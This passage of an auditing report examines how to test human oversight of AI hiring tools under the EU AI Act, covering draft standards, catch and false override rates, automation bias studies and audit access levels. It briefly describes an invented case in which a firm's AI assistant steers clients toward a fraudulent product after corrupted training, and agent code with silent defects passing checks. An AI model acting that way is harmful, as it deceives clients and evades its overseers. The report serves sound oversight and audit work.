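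The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, weakened a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. It now requires them to take measures that support AI literacy. The regulation's stated reasons include the burden on smaller companies. An auditor could once have assessed whether staff knew enough, but can now mainly assess whether the company made an effort. The competence requirement in Article 26 therefore matters more than before for the recruiters who oversee the tool.

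### A duty to test without a test

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, and the tests must ensure that the system complies with the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Together, these provisions suggest that the hiring tool's provider needs a metric for oversight, and a threshold for that metric, before the first employer buys the tool.

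The Act does not specify that measure or level. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. A tester can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but whether a person properly understands a system, or remains aware of automation bias while using it, depends on the person as well as the product.

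Until a harmonised standard for human oversight exists, the auditor should ask for the provider's record of how it will meet the oversight requirements. Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to include such a record for any requirement that harmonised standards do not cover. The record should show the provider's own measure and threshold for oversight, or that it has none.

### Oversight rules outside the EU

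Some countries already enforce rules on human involvement in automated decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, and describes their requirements as similar to the EU's but less specific.

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act generally bars decisions that substantially affect a person if they are based solely on automated profiling, for example of the person's performance at work. It has exceptions, including some for contracts. Uganda's data protection law lets a person demand in writing that a significant decision not be based solely on automated processing. Job applicants who don't know that a tool scored them are unlikely to make this demand, so the law protects few of them.

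The South African and Ugandan laws both depend on how the word "solely" is interpreted. An auditor would have to decide whether a recruiter who confirms a rejection after two seconds has taken part in the decision. Article 14 lists what the recruiter must be able to do, which gives the auditor more to check. However, the South African and Ugandan rules already apply, unlike the EU's rule for hiring tools.

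### The international documents

The closest published international document is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how an operator can observe a system's state, move the system to another state, and take over or hand back control. It also covers how to verify and validate these functions. The specification is useful for the stop button and some of the override functions.

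Controllability is only part of oversight. A recruiter may have full control of the hiring tool but never intervene, because nothing on the screen suggests that a recommendation is wrong. An auditor who relied on TS 8200 alone could establish that the recruiter can intervene, but would learn little about whether the recruiter knows when to.

ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 42105, a broader document that extends TS 8200 and covers both control and monitoring. It is meant for all types of organisation, so employers could use it as well as providers. Committee members began voting on a draft in December 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024). A 12-week ballot on a later draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), opened on 24 November 2025. Portail Qualité still listed the document as under development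 in July 2026.

ISO/IEC 42105 will still be guidance when it is finished. A provider that follows it will gain no presumption of conformity because, as the JRC researchers point out, documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support one.

### The European draft and its split

The European committee JTC 21 at first planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency together in the first part of a standard called prEN 18229. A comment period on an early version closed in November 2024, according to Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025). A year later, ETUC expected the public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment, to begin on 23 January 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

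That did not happen. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group had reviewed the last objections in early January and then sent its final version to the Commission. The Commission had decided to check all the requested standards before their enquiries. In March the Serbian institute registered a separate third part on transparency and human oversight (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). By the end of May the committee had separated these two subjects as well, and prEN 18229-3 covered only human oversight.

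The national catalogues record the split but give no reason for it, so the two explanations here are guesses. The timing suggests that the Commission's check may have contributed to it. Another plausible reason is that the committee wanted to release the part on logging, which went to enquiry in May, without waiting for the rest.

The British Standards Institution published its copy of the draft standard on oversight on 30 July (BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). Germany's standards institute followed on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). The standard was still in development later that month, so it gave providers no presumption of conformity.

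The oversight standard could still arrive before the duties apply to hiring tools. According to ETUC, the quality management standard EN 18286 failed to win enough votes in its enquiry and drew 1,288 comments. Yet Portail Qualité listed it as published in July, about six months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would publish the oversight standard around April 2027, eight months before the deadline. The Commission would still have to assess it and reference it in the Official Journal before providers gained any presumption of conformity. This estimate rests on one precedent, and agreeing on how to test people may take longer than agreeing on how to run a quality system. A provider that waits for the final text before designing its tests would take a considerable risk.

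### What the draft covers

The draft's table of contents, which DIN publishes, follows Article 14 closely. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving the system to a safe state. For the hiring tool, disregarding might mean deciding without looking at the score, overriding might mean inviting an applicant the tool would reject, and reversing might mean withdrawing a rejection already emailed. A tool could easily have the first two functions and lack the third.

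Other headings in the draft go beyond the wording of the Act. One covers the time available to react, and another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. A clause on "overload and conflict" could help an auditor assess the case of the recruiter who has 58 seconds per application. The title of another clause refers to limits on the risk that a provider may leave to measures carried out by the deployer.

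The table below sets the duties beside the closest published documents and the headings in the draft.

| Duty | Closest published document | What the auditor still lacks | Heading in the European draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of information about AI systems | A test of whether the overseer has understood the information | Training material; continuous monitoring measures |
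| Remain aware of automation bias | ISO/IEC TR 24027, a report that describes the bias | A measure of the bias and a limit on it | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Interpret outputs | ISO/IEC TS 6254, on approaches to explaining AI systems | A test of whether overseers read the output correctly | Output interpretation support |
| Disregard, override or reverse outputs | ISO/IEC TS 8200; ISO/IEC 25059 on user controllability | A minimum level, and evidence of the overseer's authority | A clause for each of the three functions |
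| Stop the system | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | A time limit suited to the use | Reaction timeframe; safe state transition |
| Two-person biometric check | None specific to this check | A way to establish that the reviewers worked separately | Reviewer independence; reviewer competency |
| Assign suitable people (Article 26) | ISO/IEC 42001, which has a general clause on competence | A caseload limit, and a test of competence for this task | Overload and conflict; review of oversight assignments |

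The clause on testing for automation bias is probably the most important one for an auditor, but it shares a single page with the clause on awareness and parts of two others. The clauses on remote biometric identification take up more than two pages. The automation bias clause therefore has little room for a full test method with a sample size, a way of choosing test cases and a threshold. It may require providers to test and leave the design of the test to them.

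The draft is unlikely to close the gap in the last row of the table. According to DIN, the draft applies mainly to organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The Commission's request concerns the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so an employer that follows the standard cannot expect to be presumed to have staffed oversight properly under Article 26. ISO/IEC 25880, a proposed standard on how organisations should put teams of people and machines into practice, might help. ETUC reports that committee members were voting in early 2026 on whether to begin work on it.

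### Are human-oversight provisions absent?

People sometimes conclude that AI standards lack provisions on human oversight. Whether they are right depends on which provisions they mean.

The claim is wrong about the law, since Article 14 deals with oversight in some detail. It is also wrong about standards work in general. TS 8200 covers part of the subject, the NIST framework lists oversight among its outcomes, and an international and a European document on oversight are in draft.

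The claim was more accurate a few years ago. When Soler Garrido and colleagues compared standards with the proposed Act in 2023, ISO and IEC had not yet published TS 8200. In 2024 the JRC brief on harmonised standards still mainly described what a future standard on oversight should contain. It cited international work that European committees could use for transparency, robustness and cybersecurity, but none for oversight. Anyone who relies on a mapping from those years will therefore miss both drafts.

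In autumn 2026 there was still no harmonised standard that set requirements for human oversight and gave auditors a way to test whether it works. The published documents help most with functions, such as buttons and explanations, and least with the overseer's time, authority and effect on the outcome. An auditor who reports this gap should describe it in those terms. If the auditor writes that "there are no provisions on human oversight", the provider can point to Article 14 and dismiss the finding.

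### Does oversight depend too much on context?

The JRC researchers wanted the future standard to help providers select oversight measures, implement them and verify that they are effective. It should define criteria for testing whether the measures prevent or reduce the system's risks, so a provider could not comply merely by listing the features of its interface. The tests should involve people where necessary, and applying the standard should lead to outcomes that someone else can verify.

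The main objection is that oversight depends too much on context for a general standard to prescribe it. This is largely right about the measures themselves. A recruiter can spend several minutes on an application and correct some mistakes the next day. Someone who supervises a fast-moving machine may have half a second to act, so a review at the end of the day would come too late. Article 14 requires measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use. The JRC researchers accepted that a standard might not be able to prescribe measures for every system.

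The European draft appears to take this into account. It sorts oversight measures into reviews after the event, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The choice among them depends on the provider's risk scenarios and the time available to react, so two providers could both follow the draft and build very different screens.

The objection is much weaker against a test method shared across sectors. Any provider can compare how many harmful errors get through with and without the overseer. In the earlier example, the hiring tool alone would recommend rejecting 380 suitable applicants a month. If recruiters caught 95 of these errors, 285 suitable applicants would still be rejected, and the auditor could report that oversight had removed a quarter of the errors. The acceptable number may differ between hiring and medicine, so a general standard could let providers justify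 their own or leave it to a later standard for each sector.

A general standard should, however, specify how providers choose the test cases. Otherwise the hiring tool's provider could test recruiters on obvious mistakes, such as a surgeon rejected for lacking a medical degree, and truthfully report that the recruiters caught 95% of the mistakes. That result would be almost no evidence of whether they notice a good applicant whom the tool marked down for a career gap.

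## Testing whether human oversight works

An auditor can confirm that human oversight exists without learning whether it improves decisions. An employer can easily show that a recruiter reviews every recommendation, that the recruiter's screen has a stop button, and that recruiters overrode 625 of last month's 10,000 recommendations. But a recruiter can approve recommendations without reading the applications, and so never notice a reason to press the button, and the 625 overrides could be corrections or new mistakes.

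The log may even be wrong about who did the reviewing. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) describes contractors OpenAI relied on to grade its chatbot's answers, several of whom lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists five gaps in human oversight that answers to a compliance questionnaire can reveal: missing measures, an inadequate interface, no working override, no alerts, and too little information for the overseer. An employer could have none of these gaps and still have recruiters who never catch the AI system's mistakes. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. An auditor needs some version of these experiments to find out whether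 recruiters catch mistakes.

### Catch rate and false override rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they override. An auditor needs both rates, because a reviewer who overrides everything has a perfect catch rate but also rejects every correct recommendation.

Suppose a tester takes 2,000 old applications that a panel of experts has already judged, and attaches wrong recommendations to 200 of them and correct ones to the rest. Ten recruiters review 200 applications each, including 20 with a wrong recommendation. Together they override 60 of the 200 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 30%, and 90 of the 1,800 correct ones, a false override rate of 5%.

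If the 200 decisions on wrong recommendations are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 24% to 37%. But they may not be independent. The catch rate would also be 30% if three careful recruiters caught all 20 of the wrong recommendations they saw and the other seven caught none. Another group of ten might include one careful recruiter or five, so the interval would greatly understate the uncertainty. The tester should therefore report each recruiter's results as well as the total.

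Recruiters who override 5% of recommendations at random will catch about 10 of the 200 wrong ones by luck. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) shows one way to deal with this. The researchers planted eight defects in a data analysis, such as dropping 519 of 10,500 rows needed for a comparison, and counted how many of 20 participants raised each one. They counted a catch only if they could tie it to words the participant had written. A tester of the hiring tool could similarly ask recruiters for a short reason with each override, if recruiters also have to give one in their normal work.

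### When review adds errors

If 5% of the 10,000 live recommendations are wrong and the recruiters perform as they did in the test, they will correct 150 of the 500 errors. They will also override 5% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which will create 475 new errors. The total will rise from 500 to 825.

The employer's records would show 625 overrides, a rate of 6.25%, which looks like active review. A team that caught all 500 errors and made 125 false overrides would have the same override rate.

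To find the break-even point, write *w* for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *C* for the catch rate and *F* for the false override rate. Out of *N* recommendations, reviewers correct *w × C × N* errors and create *(1 − w) × F × N* new ones. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*w × C > (1 − w) × F*, or equivalently *C / F > (1 − w) / w*.

When 5% of recommendations are wrong, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate for overrides to fix more errors than they introduce. In the example, it is only six times as high. With a catch rate of 30%, the recruiters would have to reduce their false override rate to below about 1.6%. They could try having a colleague confirm each override, which would take 625 second reviews a month instead of the 10,000 needed to check every recommendation. The colleague would probably also block some correct overrides.

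The same recruiters would reduce errors if the tool were wrong more than about one time in seven. Improving the tool can therefore turn useful review into harmful review, even if the recruiters work exactly as before. An auditor can't judge oversight from the two rates alone, and also needs to know how often the tool is wrong in live use. The test doesn't provide that figure, because the tester chose to make 10% of the recommendations wrong.

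Adding up errors treats them all as equally bad, which they usually aren't. Suppose the tool's 500 wrong recommendations are to reject 380 suitable applicants and to interview 120 unsuitable ones. The recruiters correct 95 of the wrong rejections and 55 of the wrong interview recommendations, for a total of 150 catches. If their false override rate is 5% for both suitable and unsuitable applicants, they also reject 81 of the 1,620 suitable applicants the tool put forward, and put forward 394 of the 7,880 unsuitable applicants it rejected.

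| Error | Tool alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicant rejected | 380 | 366 |
| Unsuitable applicant put forward | 120 | 459 |
| Total | 500 | 825 |

Human review saves 14 suitable applicants a month from rejection but sends 339 more unsuitable ones to interview. That is worthwhile only if rejecting a suitable applicant is more than about 24 times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one. If an interview costs the employer €100, the employer pays about €2,400 in extra interviews for each suitable applicant saved. Many applicants would say a fair chance at a job is worth more than that, but the employer might disagree. A slightly lower catch rate would also reduce the 14 to zero. An auditor should report the two kinds of error separately and say whether the verdict weighs them from the applicants' or the employer's point of view.

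All of these calculations require knowing which recommendations are wrong. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier question whether this can be known, because the provider and the employer may understand fairness differently and views of the right outcome can change. They think that for now only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has occurred. That seems too pessimistic for clear mistakes. If the tool misreads a date and treats a ten-year career as two years, nearly everyone will agree that its recommendation rests on an error. For less clear cases, several experts could judge the applications without seeing the tool's scores. The tester could then leave out any applications they disagree on and report how many there were.

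### Experiments on hiring

The Joint Research Centre studied oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up numbers under time pressure and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took account of gender and nationality, and a "fair" AI, which did not.

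In the summer of 2023, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. They followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice.

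Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The false override rate measures the mistakes these professionals made by rejecting good advice, which an auditor who looked only for automation bias could have missed. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, so the effects may differ in size among an employer's own recruiters. Their direction is still worrying, because human review did not stop the generic AI's bias.

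In interviews after the experiment, some of the professionals said that they rarely learn whether their decisions were right and that they want clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. A planted-error test would be one source of this data.

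People in a University of Washington experiment followed biased advice much more closely. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four trials. They had no AI advice in the first trial and neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice in the others. TechRepublic reported the main result under the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

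The four qualified candidates in each trial had equal credentials, and details such as their names signalled their race. Choosing any three of them was defensible, so a participant could follow the biased advice without making a mistake about any individual. The bias appears only across many choices, so an auditor who only plants errors in single applications would miss it. The auditor should also compare how often recruiters reject people from different groups, with and without the tool.

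NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that recruiters working with AI produced candidate lists that were fairer to both genders than those produced by recruiters or AI alone. It helped if the recruiters looked at the recommended candidates first and then searched for more themselves. Perhaps searching gave them other candidates to compare with the recommended ones, which recruiters who can only confirm or override a recommendation don't have.

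These experiments differ so much in their tasks and participants that an auditor can't apply a catch rate from any of them to the hiring tool. But they give good reasons to test the tool with the employer's own recruiters.

### Experiments on automation bias and AI agents

Published rates of automation bias can look reassuringly low because researchers divide by all assessments, including those where the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. If the AI had contradicted a correct answer in only 100 of those assessments, the experts would have given in 38% of the time. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong answer in 29 assessments, nine fewer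 than the number in which wrong advice made them abandon a correct one. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

An older experiment with 27 radiologists counted only the cases with wrong advice, and its results look far worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The supposed AI had been right on all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it.

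The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggested labels. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If the employer's recruiters normally have to justify each override in writing, a test that lets them override with one click will probably overstate their catch rate.

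AI agents carry out several steps of a task on their own, which makes their work harder to review because the reviewer did not follow how it was done. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

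Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. An auditor will therefore learn very little by asking recruiters whether they are confident in their reviews.

Activity was also a poor guide to performance. Participants who resolved a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but they spent a greater share of that time not typing, possibly because they were reading. Ranking reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could therefore place careful reviewers below careless ones.

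Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for hiring, an overseer's skill at recruiting matters more than their experience with AI tools. The choice of test case mattered even more, with the share of defects resolved ranging from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the easiest.

A better interface may not improve oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts produced the wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.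 People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people is too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but an auditor shouldn't accept faster review or more satisfied reviewers as evidence of better oversight.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the same weakness across the field, where controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their real work.

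### When reviewers know about the test

The recruiters in the example knew they were in a test, which alone could have raised their catch rate. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they started the other three. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) before seeing the results and 18 of 35 (51.4%) afterwards. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because Dissanayake and colleagues showed everyone their results and so had no comparison group.

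Alertness also seems to fade quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The difference is large, although both samples are small.

If recruiters are as alert in an announced test as the programmers were in the second half, the auditor will expect them to correct about 257 of the 500 live errors a month. If their alertness falls back to the first-half level after the test, they will correct 139.

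Instructions can have a similar effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments with a simulated medical task in which such a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted. That is a good reason to warn recruiters every day. If a tester warns them only on the day of the test, the results will reflect the warning as well as their usual performance.

Errors are also usually more common in tests than in real work. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) mentions this effect and cites evidence that planted errors can make reviewers seem better at detecting errors than they are. Recruiters who catch 30% of errors when one recommendation in ten is wrong may catch a smaller share when one in twenty is wrong.

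A more realistic test hides the planted errors in ordinary work. Over a month, the tester could add 200 fictional applications with wrong recommendations to the 10,000 real ones, raising the share of wrong recommendations only from 5% to about 7%. The employer can tell recruiters that it sometimes runs such tests, but not when. Recruiters should have their usual screen, caseload and deadlines during the test. Nobody loses a job through a planted error because the applicants are fictional, but the tester has to remove them before anyone tries to arrange an interview.

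This method can fail if a recruiter recognises the fictional applications, because they will then be alert only for those. The tester can check for this by asking other recruiters to pick the fictional applications out of a pile that also contains real ones. If they do no better than chance, the fictional applications are probably realistic enough.

### What to document about oversight

A catch rate can show that oversight fails, but not why. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) provide a framework that helps explain such failures in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 seminar in Germany for researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight is effective under this framework if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

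The framework describes three ways for oversight to be effective, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person identifies faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, people also leave correct outputs alone, and people and AI together perform better than either would alone. The catch rate measures error detection. To assess synergy, an auditor also needs the false override rate and a comparison with recruiters who work without the tool.

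The framework also divides oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a recruiter overrides a rejection. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs, such as the bias in the University of Washington experiment, so that someone can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

Along with the framework comes a template, which asks an organisation to document:

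- the task, its risks, and what the AI system does and where it is known to fail;
- the people who use the system, with their skills and authority, and the rules they work under;
- for each layer of oversight, its goals and measurable results, its tools, its staff, and how they report problems;
- which signals the overseers monitor and how often, how they assess risk and decide, and what they can do to intervene.

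Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for a hiring tool that scores recorded video interviews. Poor sound can cause transcript errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager receives warnings about transcript quality and can ignore a score. A technician monitors scores across groups, and a compliance officer decides whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Filling in the template showed that two designated overseers might each rely on the other to act.

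The example also shows that documentation can be incomplete. It leaves the decision to intervene to each overseer's training and discretion, and it doesn't say how many faulty scores the hiring manager should catch. An auditor could accept a completed template as a description of how oversight should work, and ask the employer to enter both rates under "measurable results". The researchers found the template practical in the four fields where they tried it, but they filled it in themselves and did not test whether it improves oversight.

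### Systems that act faster than people can review

Recruiters can prevent harm only if they see a recommendation before it takes effect. If a new version of the hiring tool emailed rejections two seconds after people applied, recruiters could not step in, even if their catch rate were perfect.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose sorting a system's actions by how much harm they could do and whether someone can undo them. The system would wait for approval before taking an irreversible action. It would take reversible actions of moderate risk immediately, and a person would review them before a deadline. People would review only a sample of the remaining actions.

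A delay can make an irreversible action reversible. If the tool holds each rejection email for 48 hours, recruiters can withdraw it, but only if they have time to review it. One recruiter who spends four minutes on each application can review 2,400 a month, so 7,600 of the 10,000 rejections and invitations would go out unseen after 48 hours. Paul and Nandy include a check that compares reviewers' capacity with the length of the queue, and an auditor should do the same.

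Sampling needs fewer people, but it corrects few errors directly. If recruiters review a random 500 of the 10,000 decisions, they will see about 25 of the 500 errors and, with a catch rate of 30%, correct seven or eight. A sample mainly serves to show when the tool has become worse, so that someone can stop it.

Ordinary review may be too weak even for that. With the rates in the example, recruiters override 6.25% of recommendations when 5% are wrong, and would override 7.5% if the tool's error rate doubled to 10%. The employer would probably not notice that increase in a sample of 500, because chance alone can easily move the override rate by two percentage points in either direction. The people who review the sample need more time and better information than those who do the daily work, and ideally shouldn't see the tool's recommendation until they have made their own.

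Limits on what the tool can do depend less on anyone's attention. The employer could let the tool invite applicants on its own but not reject them, or make it stop after 200 rejections in a day until a person restarts it. An auditor can test the daily limit by attempting a 201st rejection on a copy of the tool. However, that limit doesn't protect a suitable applicant who is the 50th person rejected that day. Someone also has to foresee which actions need a limit.

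Failures are harder to foresee when agents choose their own steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, and that reviewing only its outputs does not reliably catch errors. It concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. But Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, which might also need guardrails that developers build in before deployment.

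Both concerns are reasonable, and together they suggest giving such agents only a short list of permitted actions and having people approve any that are hard to undo. If the employer can neither restrict an agent this way nor review its actions in time, the auditor should report that nobody is overseeing it effectively, even if a person's name appears in the log.

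## The transparency and logs an auditor needs

An auditor checking whether the recruiter named in a log really reviewed an application needs information that almost nobody else asks for. The documents providers already write about their tools for buyers, applicants and the general public rarely contain it, though providers may be tempted to give them to auditors anyway.

### Four audiences for information

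An auditor needs records detailed enough to check whether the companies told everyone else the truth about the hiring tool. The public may want to know which employers use the tool and how well it works in general. The employer needs instructions that explain what a score means and when to distrust it. A rejected applicant wants to know that a tool scored them, what counted against them, and how to challenge the decision.

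Suppose the provider states on its website that the tool agrees with past recruiters 92% of the time, and warns in its instructions that scores are less reliable for people with career gaps. The employer writes to an applicant that their recent experience was too short. Even if all of this is accurate, an auditor with no other evidence wouldn't know how many suitable people with career gaps the tool recommended rejecting in March. The auditor's evidence would also be of little use to the applicant, who can't learn much from 10,000 log entries and shouldn't see other people's applications.

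From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used an unusually simple rule to decide whose student grants to check. It had three factors: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. Anyone could have understood the rule, but none of the factors mentions a student's origin, so publishing it would not have been enough to expose its effect. Verma and colleagues report that DUO gave data and documentation to outside auditors, who found that the rule indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

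The review defines a system as auditable if someone independent can systematically evaluate it against standards, even when its workings are opaque. A neural network that nobody can explain may therefore be fairly easy to audit if the employer keeps good records, but without a record of what a tool did, it is hard to audit even if anyone can download its code.

### What each level of access can answer

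Researchers usually describe an auditor's access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

"Grey-box" access has at least two meanings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it calculates. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to logs, settings and other records of the system in use, but not the weights or training data. An auditor whose contract promises "grey-box access" could get either, so the contract should list the items the auditor will receive.

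| What the auditor can reach | A question it can answer | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does adding a career gap to an otherwise identical application lower its score? | Why it does, and what recruiters do with the score |
| The employer's logs and settings | How often did recruiters override a rejection in March? | How the model arrived at its scores |
| The model's internals | Could any change within a chosen range turn this recommendation into a rejection? | Where the model learned to mark people down |
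| The training data | Did past recruiters reject people with career gaps more often than others? | Whether the provider noticed |
| The provider's records and staff | Did the provider know about the problem before it sold the tool? | Whether the tool now behaves as the records describe |

An auditor can make an important finding from a system's outputs alone. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru submitted a diverse set of faces to commercial programs that classify gender. According to Verma and colleagues, IBM's program misclassified roughly 35% of dark-skinned women and 1% of light-skinned men, and IBM later released more diverse training data.

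*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. They can both be right. With only black-box access, an auditor can add employment gaps to applications and prove that a hiring tool marks people down for them, but can't tell whether the tool learned this from old decisions or follows a rule that somebody wrote.

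An auditor with black-box access also needs to be allowed many submissions. Suppose that adding a gap to an application turns an interview recommendation into a rejection in about 5% of cases. The auditor needs about 1,800 pairs of applications, or 3,600 submissions, to measure that share to within one percentage point. If the provider allows 100 submissions a day, the test will take more than five weeks, and the provider may update the model before it ends.

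The rows of the table don't build on one another. An auditor with the weights but no logs could analyse a score in great detail without knowing whether a recruiter ever looked at it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly argues that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

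Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to illustrate how findings depend on access. In it, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can use its logs to rule out some causes. The assistant's provider can link the behaviour to corrupted training examples. A regulator who sees only outputs can establish that the behaviour is harmful and systematic, but not what caused it. In the final report, each claim is given a level of confidence based on the access used to support it, which would be a good practice for auditors too.

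### The transparency and logging standards

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. It defines the items and relates them to the needs of different groups. An auditor can use it to find omissions in a provider's documents, such as the origin of the training data, but not to check whether the documents are accurate.

The draft European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, will contain both requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is meant to support Article 13 of the AI Act, which covers instructions for use, so the finished standard will probably improve the instructions employers receive more than the evidence available to auditors.

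Logs are closer to what an auditor needs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *EU AI Act* (2025), an explanation by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and significant modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its use. The Act sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification but not for other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Biometric identification logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

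Two draft standards are meant to supply the detail. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical specification. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, adapts that specification to the AI Act and contains the annex on which a presumption of conformity depends.

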